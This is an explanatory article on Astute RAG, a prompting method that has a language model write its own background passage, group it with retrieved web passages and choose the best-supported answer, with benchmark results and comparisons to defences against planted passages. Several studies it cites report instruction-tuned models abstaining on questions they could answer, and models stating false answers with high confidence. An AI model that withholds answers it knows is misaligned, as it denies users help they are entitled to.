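# Astute RAG: combining a language model's own knowledge with unreliable retrieved passages

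## Unreliable retrieval and conflicts with what a model already knows

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software uses a question to fetch a handful of passages from a search engine or document collection, then gives a language model a prompt containing both the question and the passages. Developers use RAG because a model's training data ends at some date and covers obscure subjects thinly. Retrieved passages can fill those gaps, and they give readers something to check the answer against.

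Retrieval can also do harm. A model has internal knowledge, meaning what it can state from its training alone. Sometimes that knowledge is right and the retrieved passages are wrong, and a model that relies on the passages then answers worse than it would have without them. Astute RAG is a prompting method designed to withstand poor search results without giving up the benefit of good ones. Wang, Wan and colleagues at Google Cloud AI Research released it in October 2024 and published it at the ACL 2025 conference in Vienna the following July. The model writes down what it already knows, compares that with the passages and answers from whatever it judges most reliable. The method starts after the passages have arrived, so it doesn't change the search engine. It requires no training and works on models that users can reach only through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns text.

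Some retrieved passages are irrelevant. For example, a search for the best-actor winner in the year of *Titanic* may turn up a page on Walt Disney's record number of Oscars. Others are on the subject but mistaken, because the page is out of date, its author made an error, or the text was never meant seriously. Wang and colleagues mention a satirical article advising people to eat at least one rock a day, which a model might cite as real advice. Noisy retrieval returns irrelevant or mistaken passages that nobody planted. In poisoning, an attacker deliberately plants passages to make a system give a chosen answer. A planted passage may read just like an honest error, but the attacker can tailor its wording to the question.

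### How often search results and memory disagree

Before proposing a remedy, Wang and colleagues measured the problem, using two quantities. Retrieval precision is the share of passages retrieved for a question that contain the correct answer:

$$\text{retrieval precision} = \frac{\text{retrieved passages containing the correct answer}}{\text{all retrieved passages}}$$

They checked this by string matching, which is rough. A passage can contain the right name while making some other claim about it.

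The other quantity is knowledge conflict. The model answers each question twice, once without passages and once with them, and a conflict is a question where exactly one answer is correct. This is narrower than the everyday sense of the word, since two different wrong answers do not count.

The study used 1,042 short-answer questions from four existing sets. NQ (Natural Questions) contains real Google queries, TriviaQA covers general trivia, and BioASQ tests biomedical knowledge. PopQA asks about "long-tail" subjects, which are obscure people and works that rarely appear in training text. For each question, the researchers ran a Google search, took the first ten websites that would open, and extracted the paragraph corresponding to Google's snippet from each. They did not choose questions based on what the search returned. Choosing questions with good passages would have made search look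 better than it is.

About 70% of the retrieved passages did not contain the correct answer. On 19.2% of the questions, or about 200, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer from internal knowledge conflicted with its answer using retrieval. Internal knowledge was right in 47.4% of these conflicts and the answer with retrieval in 52.6%, a difference too small to favour either source with so few questions.

Retrieval raised Claude's score only from 54.5% to 55.5%, because it corrected Claude's answers to about 10% of all questions but made correct answers wrong on about 9%. Always choosing the better of Claude's answers with and without retrieval would have raised the score to between 64% and 65%.

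For most of the stronger models, conflicts were most frequent at a precision of about 10%, where one passage in ten contains the answer. They generally became less frequent as precision rose, since a model given several correct passages seldom answers wrongly, and facts that are easy to find on the web were probably in its training data. Conflicts were also much rarer at 0% than at 10%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a search which finds no answer tends to return irrelevant passages more than incorrect ones. At 10%, the search has at least found the right subject, so the other nine passages are more likely to contain plausible wrong answers, such as a competing name or a nearby date. The definition of a conflict probably contributes too. Without a correct passage, the model's answer with retrieval is seldom right, and on an obscure subject its answer without retrieval is often wrong as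 well. Two wrong answers do not count as a conflict. Still, Wang and colleagues found that Claude did much worse with passages than without them when precision was close to zero, and that retrieval helped from about 20% upwards.

Whether retrieval paid off also depended on the question set. The table gives accuracy in percent, first without retrieval and then with it.

| Model | NQ | TriviaQA | BioASQ | PopQA |
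|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.1 → 44.4 | 82.0 → 76.7 | 50.4 → 58.0 | 29.8 → 36.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44.8 → 42.7 | 80.2 → 76.0 | 45.8 → 55.2 | 25.3 → 33.7 |
| Mistral-Large | 46.8 → 43.1 | 79.5 → 77.4 | 43.7 → 55.9 | 24.7 → 36.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 29.8 → 39.3 | 67.8 → 66.8 | 34.3 → 49.0 | 23.0 → 32.6 |

Wang and colleagues explain the losses on NQ and TriviaQA by saying that the models could already answer many of the questions, so noisy passages had more chances to turn right answers into wrong ones. BioASQ and PopQA cover specialised and obscure topics, on which the passages supplied new information. The results for Mistral-Nemo, the smallest of the four models, fit this explanation. Without retrieval it answered far fewer NQ questions correctly than the others did, and retrieval raised its NQ score by almost ten points. But prior knowledge cannot fully explain the results,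 because Claude's unaided score was higher on BioASQ than on NQ, yet retrieval helped it on BioASQ and hurt it on NQ. The quality of the search results presumably also differed between the datasets.

### Whether newer models are still misled

Those four models date from 2024 and have long been superseded. Whether their successors still have the problem depends a good deal on what the bad passages contain.

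Models handle ordinary search noise fairly well. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, gave 11 models 1,500 questions with 5 to 100 Wikipedia passages. They measured, among other things, how often an answer with retrieval was at least as good as the answer without it. All the models scored above 80% on this and two related measures, and GPT-4o and o3-mini passed 90%. The first measure is lenient, since a model automatically passes any question it gets wrong without retrieval, and Wikipedia is cleaner than the open web. Larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones because they had more correct answers to lose. With retrieval, Mistral-Large went from right to wrong on roughly 14% of the questions. Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026), in *IRB*, used questions built from recent Wikipedia articles and found that reasoning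 models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, were more reliable when retrieval was incorrect or contradicted internal knowledge. They also concluded that a better search component was likely to be a more cost-effective way to improve accuracy than a larger model.

In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) wrote one clean document and twelve damaged ones for each of their questions, which came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Documents with a false answer overturned between 25% and 72% of the answers that models got right with clean documents, while numerical typos and uninformative filler did much less harm. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 42.3% without retrieval, 98.6% with clean documents and 27% with false ones. A model's accuracy without retrieval did not predict how well it withstood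 damaged documents. The test was severe because, for each kind of damage, the models received only documents damaged in that way.

Filler may look less harmful on that multiple-choice exam than it is in practice, because the format pushes a model towards picking an answer, while in free answering it can decline. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) reports results for Gemma 3 27B on easy TriviaQA questions. The version trained to follow instructions was right 90.4% of the time with a relevant passage but only 1.7% with a random one, when it abstained on 97.6% of questions. The base version, without that training, still got 89.4% right with a random passage, so the instruction-trained model was abstaining on questions it had the knowledge to answer.

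Some retrieved passages are true but about something slightly different, such as California's minimum wage for 2016 when the question concerns 2015. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared such passages with false ones that supported the same wrong answer, using six open-weight models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. On questions the models could answer unaided, the true but off-target passages led them to the wrong answer 29.3% of the time, and the false ones 75.4%. Adding a correct passage cut these rates to 0.9% and 21.0%. For the false passages, the rate was 3.9% when the correct passage came first and 38.1% when the false one did. These rates may not apply to large proprietary models, which the study did not include.

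Search agents, which are models that run their own searches, often do not look far enough for other sources to check what they find. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) inserted factual documents answering slightly different questions into the collections that agents search, and accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by 17.3 at worst. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), a single plausible falsehood at the top of the search results caused large losses in frontier models even though correct evidence was available. *DRNOISE* (2026) found that agents that adopted such a falsehood tended to run shorter searches that covered fewer of the relevant records.

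### Whether models favour context or memory

Older studies disagreed on this. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) traces much of the disagreement to how the false passages were made. When researchers swapped a single name in an existing text, models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, perhaps because the rest of the passage still fitted the original name. When the false passage was fluent and coherent, models followed it about 96% of the time.

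In his own experiment, he put one false sentence before each of 450 PopQA questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Some of that is reasonable, since he did not restrict the test to questions the models could answer, and a model that can't answer a question on its own has little basis for rejecting the false sentence. But even on the most popular third of the subjects, four of the five models followed it at least 94% of the time.

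Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, using only questions that each of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, answered correctly at least 80% of the time without help. Given a document arguing for a wrong answer, the models adopted that answer in most cases, though GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 kept their own answer more often than the other three. Only about a third of responses flagged any contradiction, and those that did were much more likely to stay with the right answer. In another experiment, with realistic writing tasks, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible falsehoods but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which readers are also least likely to catch.

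Whether a model adopts a passage's answer over its own also depends on how familiar it is with the subject and how the prompt is worded. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, wrote false news passages about events before and after the models' training ended, and told the models to resolve any disagreement by giving the answer they believed correct. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer on 42.7% of the earlier events and 92.0% of the later ones, about which it could have known very little. A second instruction gave the passage priority, but also told the model to check the passage's reliability and either answer from it or abstain. On the earlier events, this raised GPT-5.1's adoption of false answers to 74.8% and cut its accuracy with true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly through abstentions. The priority rule outweighed the request to check. A prompt that warned of misleading passages and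 put the model's own knowledge first recovered between 82.5% and 98.9% of the displaced answers, depending on the model. Any prompting method for conflicting evidence, including Astute RAG, has to establish in its wording whether the passages or the model's own knowledge take priority.

Whether the model has already stated its own answer also matters. When Jeripity Venkata had the models answer before showing them the false sentence, Claude's rate of following it fell from 99.1% to 85.1% and GPT-5.5's from 98.4% to 84.0%. Those rates are still high, but all five models followed the false sentence less often when the fact was well known than when it was obscure. Cao and colleagues put the model's unaided draft answer in the prompt beside ordinary retrieved passages. Of the two alternative prompts they tested, only this one consistently made models more robust, but it also seemed to lower the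 best accuracy the models could reach with retrieval, perhaps because a model can stick to its draft even when the draft is wrong.

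## How Astute RAG elicits, groups and weighs evidence

Astute RAG also puts the model's own knowledge into the prompt, but as a background passage instead of a draft answer. The model writes this passage before it sees any search results, so the results cannot influence it. It then sorts the passage and the search results into groups whose members agree, proposes an answer for each group and picks one. Wang and colleagues gave neither source priority. In the final prompt, they told the model to choose the most accurate and best-supported answer, so it decides between memory and retrieval for each question.

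### The procedure

The inputs are a question $q$, a list of retrieved passages $E = [e_1, \ldots, e_n]$ and a language model $\mathcal{M}$. The user also sets two numbers: $\hat{m}$, the most passages the model may write from memory, and $t$, the number of rounds of consolidation. In the first call, the model receives the question with a prompt, $p_{gen}$, and writes a list of internal passages $I$:

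$$I = [i_1, \ldots, i_m] = \mathcal{M}(p_{gen}, q, \hat{m}), \qquad m \le \hat{m}$$

The prompt instructs the model to write a document with accurate and relevant information that answers the question, and to say so if it doesn't know the answer. The model can therefore write fewer than $\hat{m}$ passages, or none. Wang and colleagues call these instructions "constitutional principles", after Constitutional AI, which uses written principles to train a model, but Astute RAG only includes them in the prompt. The default is $\hat{m} = 1$, and the published prompt requests a single document. It has no slot for $\hat{m}$, so anyone who wants several passages has to reword it.

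A program then joins the two lists into one, $D_0 = E \oplus I$, and records each passage's source in a list of labels, $S_0$, using 1 for retrieval and 0 for memory. The labels don't include a website name, date or reputation, so a satirical article and a medical journal article both get a 1. The model can tell them apart only by their content.

By default $t = 1$, and a second call does the rest:

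$$a = \mathcal{M}(p_{ans}, q, \langle D_0, S_0 \rangle)$$

Under the prompt $p_{ans}$, the model first consolidates the passages. It summarises those that agree in one short document, keeps conflicting claims in separate documents and leaves out irrelevant content. For each new document, it notes whether the content came from memory or retrieval and which original passages it drew on. It then proposes an answer with a confidence score for each group and selects one. All of this happens in a single response, so the model writes out its grouping before choosing an answer, and a reader can trace that answer back to numbered passages.

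The model writes the confidence score itself, and the score isn't a calibrated probability, so answers given 95% confidence may not be right about 95% of the time. The model also chooses between the groups itself, without a program that selects the highest score, so it could in principle choose a group with a lower one.

Setting $t$ above 1 adds separate consolidation calls before the final one. They use a third prompt, $p_{con}$, which has the same consolidation instructions but doesn't ask for an answer. The loop in the published algorithm mixes up its indices, but the evident meaning is:

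$$\langle D_j, S_j \rangle = \mathcal{M}(p_{con}, q, \langle D_0, S_0 \rangle, \langle D_{j-1}, S_{j-1} \rangle), \qquad j = 1, \ldots, t-1$$

Each round takes the original documents and the output of the previous round. In the first round these are the same. Because the originals stay in the prompt, the model can recover a passage that it wrongly dropped earlier. The final call receives $D_0$ and $D_{t-1}$, consolidates once more and answers. The total is $t + 1$ calls, or two by default. Wang and colleagues suggest more rounds when the retrieved text is long.

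### Two worked examples

In one of the paper's examples, the question is who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. Claude's internal passage wrongly says that Zachary Levi plays Dave Seville in all the films. Consolidation produces three groups:

| Group | Documents | Content | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Four retrieved | Jason Lee plays David Seville in the live-action films | 95% |
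| B | One from memory, one retrieved | Zachary Levi plays Toby Seville, "who becomes David Seville" | 25% |
| C | Five retrieved | Irrelevant | none |

The model correctly chooses Jason Lee. It attributes Levi's low score partly to a conflict between its own memory and the external sources. The model treats the two answers as rivals, but their scores add up to 120%, so they can't both be probabilities of being the one right answer. Group B also shows that consolidation can blur evidence, because its summary merges the two men even though Levi plays a different character, Toby. Ordinary RAG had already answered this question correctly, and Astute RAG reached the same answer despite adding a false memory.

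The other example shows the opposite. Asked who won the best-actor Oscar when *Titanic* was nominated, Claude with ordinary RAG gave no answer, because most of the search results covered other things, such as the film's 14 nominations. With Astute RAG, the internal passage named Jack Nicholson, for *As Good as It Gets*, and one search result agreed. Claude combined the two and answered correctly, having used its own knowledge to find the one useful result among ten. It stated 100% confidence, which was high for an answer based on one web page and its own memory.

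### How it differs from related methods

The idea of writing a passage from memory comes from GenRead. In *Generate rather than Retrieve*, Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022) had a model write a background document and then answer from it, without any search. This raised the accuracy of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, on Natural Questions from 20.9% to 28.0%. They argue that writing a document is closer to a model's original training than answering a question is, so it draws out more of what the model has learned. That is a reason for Astute RAG to ask for a passage and not just an answer. The version of GenRead in Wang and colleagues' comparison also includes search results, but it does not ask the model to reconcile them with the generated document.

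Self-Route switches between sources. *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024) introduced it to save money on long documents. The model first tries to answer from a few excerpts, and receives the full text only if it labels the question unanswerable from them. Wang and colleagues changed the fallback so that the model answers from memory instead. This works when the search results are plainly unhelpful. But if a passage contains a plausible wrong answer, the model treats the question as answerable and doesn't fall back on its memory.

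*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which is designed to withstand planted passages. It splits the search results into small groups by their position in the list, before the model has read them. The model answers from each group separately, and a program combines the answers, for example by keeping the keywords that appear in enough of them. In the version that Wang and colleagues tested, every passage was its own group. A bad passage can affect only its own group's answer, and for some questions Xiang and colleagues can prove a minimum answer quality whatever an attacker writes in a limited number of passages. Astute RAG groups passages by content, after the model has read them all in one prompt. One passage can change how the model reads the others, so Astute RAG offers no such guarantee.

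Other methods change how the model reasons or how many times it answers. In InstructRAG, by Wei, Chen and Meng (2024), the model explains which passages are useful and how they lead to the answer. Its designers had a model write such explanations for questions with known answers, then used them as examples or training data. Wang and colleagues tested only the instruction, without the examples or training. They also tested universal self-consistency (USC), which has the model answer several times and aggregates the results. This can reduce random errors, but every answer depends on the same search results.

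Google has since developed another approach, which checks whether the retrieved text is enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it supports some plausible answer. That answer may be false, since the check has to work when the correct answer is unknown. Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments of sufficiency matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. But a single fluent falsehood can pass the check, so the check can't replace a comparison between sources. It also counts contradictory text as insufficient unless something in the text resolves the contradiction, whereas Astute RAG is designed to resolve contradictions itself.

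*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) describes combining this check with the model's self-rated confidence to decide when the model should decline to answer. A newer Google system uses the check to trigger more searches. In an example from *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026), a doctor asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds nothing on allergies, so the system searches the records again for terms such as "rashes". Astute RAG would instead turn to the model's memory, which wouldn't help with a private medical record.

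### Why the method should work

The argument for Astute RAG has four premises: retrieval is often bad, the model's memory is right often enough to help, their errors tend to differ, and the model can judge which group of evidence is better.

Wang and colleagues found that retrieval is often bad, at least for open web search. Even clean search results can lower accuracy if the prompt forbids the model to use anything else. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model with that instruction scored about six points lower with clean retrieved passages than with none. When the passages were true but off-topic, it declined to answer in all 147 runs, including on questions it could answer unaided. The questions concerned well-known subjects, which a model is more likely to answer correctly from memory. Still, the result shows why it helps to write out the model's own knowledge as a passage, which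 the model can then consider as evidence.

Whether the model's memory is right often enough depends on the subject. It was right in nearly half of the conflicts that Wang and colleagues measured, but they used public facts, many of them well known. The model may know nothing about private documents or recent events. Xiang and colleagues assume for RobustRAG that prior knowledge is unavailable or unreliable, because otherwise retrieval would be unnecessary. That assumption seems too strict, because a model can know part of an answer. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient, including on some questions that they got wrong without any context. Models can evidently combine partial evidence with partial memory to reach an answer. When the model knows nothing relevant, Astute RAG relies on it to say so, but in the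 *Alvin* example Claude confidently wrote something false.

Agreement between memory and a web page is informative only if their errors are sufficiently independent. Suppose that two sources each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are right is:

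$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} = \frac{0.49}{0.58} \approx 0.84$$

If one source copies the other, they always agree, and the chance that their shared answer is right stays at 70%. If it copies half the time and answers independently otherwise, the chance is about 75% when they agree. Agreement is stronger evidence on open questions, because independent errors seldom coincide. With ten equally likely wrong answers, two independent sources that agree would be right about 98% of the time.

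In practice, models choose some wrong answers much more often than others. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, and more accurate models shared more errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a corresponding figure of 87% on legal questions. In that study, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

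Those studies compare models with each other, and a model may have less in common with a web page than with another model. But models learn from the web, so a popular error can reach both the model's memory and the search results from the same original page. Retrieved pages can also copy one another. It is unclear whether the four pages that supported Jason Lee were independent, and the prompt does not include an instruction to check.

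AI-written web pages make this worse. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, warn that such pages can dominate search results and make the sources less diverse. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, ran 1,528 simulations in which models retrieved articles written from their own earlier answers. In 79.6% of them, the model eventually gave essentially the same response every time. One such article could be enough to start this, because models cited their own articles more than others, even after the researchers controlled for quality. The questions had no single right answer (one was about the best Twitch streamers), so the simulations show a loss of variety but don't establish that models would get facts wrong. Still, Astute RAG would label a retrieved page "external" even if the same model had written it, and the model could then treat its own words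 as outside confirmation.

The hardest premise to defend is that the model can judge which group is better, since the same model writes the internal passage, sorts the evidence and chooses between the groups. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the stated confidence of four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters differed from their accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on average. When the researchers placed two passages with a wrong answer beside a correct passage, two models they examined closely stayed about as confident as with the correct passage alone, though their confidence became a worse guide to accuracy.

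Astute RAG doesn't need accurate confidence scores, as long as the better group gets the higher score. But the four models were poor even at ranking, giving their correct answers higher confidence than their wrong ones only 55% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. However, this test compared answers to different questions, while Astute RAG has the model compare rival answers to the same question with the evidence laid out, which may be easier. The models were also much smaller than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work less well with weaker models.

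Liu and colleagues propose a simpler rule. They argue that if any retrieved passage supports a wrong answer, the model can't reliably tell which passages are true and should answer from memory. In the *Alvin* example, where one retrieved page supported Levi, that rule would have given the wrong actor.

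## Accuracy with noisy, conflicting or ambiguous passages

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on ordinary Google results was 61.7% with Astute RAG, up from 55.5% with plain RAG. Wang and colleagues gave every retrieval method the same ten passages for each of the 1,042 questions, and marked an answer correct if it contained the reference answer. The table gives overall accuracy in percent, including the best of the five other methods they tried with each model.

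| Model | No retrieval | Plain RAG | Best compared method | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.5 | 55.5 | 58.8 (InstructRAG) | 61.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.3 | 53.7 | 57.6 (Self-Route) | 59.2 |
| Mistral-Large | 51.1 | 54.7 | 59.5 (USC) | 59.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 40.2 | 48.3 | 51.2 (Self-Route) | 51.3 |

Astute RAG came first with all four models, leading the runner-up by 30 questions with Claude, 17 with Gemini, four with Mistral-Large and one with Mistral-Nemo. A score near 60% on this many questions has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Testing every method on the same questions cancels some of that error, but the two Mistral leads are still too small to mean much. However, USC, the runner-up with Mistral-Large, used about three times as many tokens as Astute RAG. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and API providers charge for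 them. The next-best method with Mistral-Large, InstructRAG, scored only 56.7%.

The gains also varied by question set. On NQ and TriviaQA, where plain retrieval had made the three larger models worse, Astute RAG beat both plain RAG and no retrieval. On BioASQ's biomedical questions, each model did better with at least one other method than with Astute RAG. In the first version of their paper, Wang and colleagues wrote that Astute RAG outperformed the other methods on every question set, but in the final version they limited the claim to overall accuracy.

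Astute RAG's headline figures, relative improvements over the best compared method of 6.85% for Claude and 4.13% for Gemini, are too high for the scores in the table. With one round of consolidation, Claude scores 61.71 against 58.83 for the best compared method, a relative gain of 4.9%. The 6.85% matches a run with three rounds, which scored 62.86. Gemini's relative gain is 2.8% with one round and 3.7% with two, its best run.

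In *TrustRAG*, another group (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) later ran Astute RAG on different data as a comparison for their own defence against planted passages. With GPT-4o and no planted passages, Astute RAG scored 81% against plain RAG's 76% on NQ, and 85% against 81% on MS-MARCO, another question-answering set. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, it scored 80% against 82%. The differences are small, and each set apparently had about 100 questions, but the results fit a modest gain on simple factual questions.

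### How much resolving conflicts can add

Most of Claude's gain came from knowledge conflicts, which made up 19.2% of the questions. Internal knowledge was right in 47.4% of these, or 9.1% of all questions. Subtracting that from Claude's unaided score of 54.5% leaves 45.4% of questions that it answered correctly both ways. Always choosing the right answer in a conflict would therefore give:

$$45.4\% + 19.2\% = 64.6\%$$

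On the remaining 35.4% of questions both answers were wrong, so choosing between them could not help.

Astute RAG gave the right answer in about 80% of conflicts, compared with 52.6% for plain RAG. If it had done no better or worse than plain RAG on all the other questions, its score would have been:

$$45.4\% + 0.80 \times 19.2\% \approx 60.8\%$$

Astute RAG actually scored 61.7%, so better choices in conflicts explain about 5.3 of the 6.2 points it gained over plain RAG. The other 0.9 points, roughly ten questions, are the net result of correctly answering some questions that Claude had got wrong both with and without retrieval, and perhaps getting a few wrong that Claude had got right both ways. Combining partly correct information from memory and search may explain the newly correct answers, as Wang and colleagues say, but it contributed much less than choosing well between two existing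 answers.

Claude resolved four in five conflicts correctly, while random guessing would get half right. This is good evidence that Claude could judge which source to believe, at least when the errors were ordinary web errors.

Wang and colleagues also had a language model grade the intermediate steps. It accepted 98.2% of the consolidations and 95.0% of the confidence scores. The grader checked only whether the grouping fitted the input passages and whether the confidence fitted the grouped evidence, so Astute RAG could pass both checks and still answer wrongly because the evidence was bad. It got 38% of the questions wrong. If the grader saw all the questions, it accepted both steps for at least four-fifths of those wrong answers.

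### When the search finds nothing useful

None of the ten passages contained the answer for 34% of the NQ questions, 18% of TriviaQA, 24% of BioASQ and 50% of PopQA. Those rates work out at about 30% of all questions, although Wang and colleagues report about 20%. When retrieval precision was close to zero, Astute RAG was the only retrieval method that didn't make Claude less accurate than it was with no passages. It was also the most accurate method when precision was high, so it didn't avoid this harm by ignoring good search results.

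A harsher test used RGB, a benchmark introduced in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2023). It pairs questions drawn from news articles with text from web searches, divided into positive documents, which contain the answer, and negative ones, which do not. Wang and colleagues gave Claude only negative documents, five per question. Plain RAG scored more than 50 points below Claude without retrieval. The other methods recovered part of that loss, but only Astute RAG came close to the score without retrieval.

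The test provides little evidence about passages that argue for a false answer, because nobody planted these documents or wrote them to mislead. It also suited a method that relies on the model's memory, since Claude must have known the answers to more than half of the questions for plain RAG to lose more than 50 points.

The scoring probably widened the gap too. RGB's designers use all-negative sets to test whether a model declines to answer when the documents don't support one. Wang and colleagues gave credit only for correct answers, so a model that truthfully reported finding no answer in the documents got none. Some of plain RAG's losses may therefore have been refusals, which are still failures when the model knows the answer but are much less harmful than false statements.

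### Which parts of the method matter

Wang and colleagues tested reduced versions of the method with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table also includes GenRead, which adds a passage generated from the model's own knowledge without filtering or consolidation.

| Version | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 53.7 |
| GenRead | 54.7 |
| Filtering the retrieved passages | 54.8 |
| Filtering both retrieved and memory passages | 57.9 |
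| Astute RAG without source labels | 58.6 |
| Astute RAG | 59.2 |

Adding a memory passage or filtering the search results gained only about a point each. Doing both gained 4.2 points, roughly three-quarters of the full method's improvement. This makes sense, since a filter can remove distracting text but can't supply a missing answer, while a memory passage can supply the answer but may get lost among ten others. (GenRead words its request for a passage differently, which may explain part of the difference.)

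Consolidation seems to play a smaller role in these results than Wang and colleagues conclude when they call it critical. Grouping the passages, comparing the groups and labelling their sources added 1.3 points over filtering alone, or about 14 questions. A simpler prompt could get most of the benefit by asking the model to write a passage from memory, drop whatever is irrelevant and then answer.

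Gemini answered about six more questions correctly overall with source labels than without them. It got six more right on NQ, one more on each of BioASQ and PopQA, and two fewer on TriviaQA. This is weak evidence that knowing where a passage came from helps the model.

The instruction to admit ignorance only partly worked. With a limit of one memory passage, Claude wrote an average of 0.69 passages per question, so it declined on about 31% of questions. Without retrieval, it answered only 54.5% correctly, so for at least one question in seven it must have written a passage despite getting the answer wrong, as in the *Alvin and the Chipmunks* example. Raising the limit increased the average to 1.24 passages and the score from 61.7% to 62.0%, a gain of three questions.

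Two other methods did worse. In one, Gemini answered from memory and then revised its answer using the passages, which scored 57.5%, almost the same as Self-Route. The other, CompAct, compresses the retrieved text before the model answers. It scored 48.4% with Claude and 46.0% with Gemini, well below their scores without retrieval. Wang and colleagues found that compression often removed helpful information and did not reliably identify which of two conflicting claims was wrong. The order of the passages hardly mattered. Claude's score with Astute RAG stayed between 61.4% and 62.0% across five orderings.

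### Extra rounds and running cost

More rounds of consolidation raised Claude's score slightly, from 61.7% with one round to 62.7% with two and 62.9% with three. Gemini's score rose from 59.2% to 59.7% with the second round, then fell back to 59.2% with the third. That third round improved Gemini's results on BioASQ and PopQA but lowered its NQ score from 51.5% to 48.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that repeated consolidation mainly cleans up external evidence, which matters less for NQ and TriviaQA. That explains why an extra round might not help on those datasets, but not why it would lower a score. The drop may have happened because each rewrite gives the model another chance to omit or distort a correct detail.

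Wang and colleagues report that Astute RAG's default procedure uses less than 5% more tokens than plain RAG. The ten retrieved passages make up most of the text, and the procedure sends them to the model only once.

Zhou and colleagues timed 100 queries from each of three question sets on Llama 3.1 8B, and Astute RAG took 1.7 to 2.0 times as long as plain RAG. A model reads a long prompt quickly but writes its output one token at a time, and Astute RAG has it write a memory passage and a set of summaries before the answer. The second call also can't start until the first finishes. Zhou and colleagues counted three calls per question, while the default is two, so they may have timed a slower version. Astute RAG was still far faster than RobustRAG, which queries the model separately for each passage and took 11 to 12 times as long as plain RAG.

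### Questions with more than one right answer

The published prompt instructs the model to select a single answer, which suits a question such as who won an Oscar in a given year. But if someone asks when Michael Jordan was born, 1963 is right for the basketball player and 1956 for the computer scientist. A method that treats passages giving these two years as conflicting will discard a correct answer.

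Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, tested Astute RAG on three sets of questions. FaithEval's questions have one right answer but come with contradictory documents. AmbigDocs questions have several right answers because different people or things share a name. The researchers built the third set, RAMDocs, by adding false and irrelevant documents to 500 AmbigDocs questions. They made each false document by replacing the right answer in a retrieved text with a plausible wrong one. The average RAMDocs question has 2.2 right answers and 5.5 documents, of which 3.8 support a right answer.

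A response counted as correct only if it included every right answer and none of the wrong answers found only in the false documents. For example, if the right answers for Jordan's birth year were 1963 and 1956 and a false document gave 1998, then "1963 and 1956" would pass, but "1963" alone or a list of all three years would fail. A system can therefore score low by leaving out a right answer, even if it states nothing false.

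The table gives these scores in percent. MADAM-RAG is the researchers' own method.

| Model | Method | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Plain RAG | 27.3 | 54.2 | 32.6 |
| | Astute RAG | 37.1 | 46.8 | 31.8 |
| | MADAM-RAG | 43.1 | 58.2 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Plain RAG | 38.5 | 41.2 | 20.6 |
| | Astute RAG | 44.6 | 39.8 | 20.8 |
| | MADAM-RAG | 57.7 | 52.7 | 26.4 |
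| GPT-4o-mini | Plain RAG | 21.0 | 51.5 | 25.0 |
| | Astute RAG | 34.0 | 15.0 | 13.0 |
| | MADAM-RAG | 38.5 | 63.0 | 28.0 |

On FaithEval, where each question has one right answer, Astute RAG beat plain RAG by 6 to 13 points with all three models. It also beat the models' unaided scores of 26% to 31%, so it wasn't relying only on what the models already knew. On AmbigDocs it lost to plain RAG with every model, narrowly with Qwen and by 36.5 points with GPT-4o-mini. The GPT-4o-mini scores seem to come from a sample smaller than 500 questions, since its unaided RAMDocs score of 2.5% would mean 12.5 correct answers out of 500, but sampling error could not produce a gap that large.

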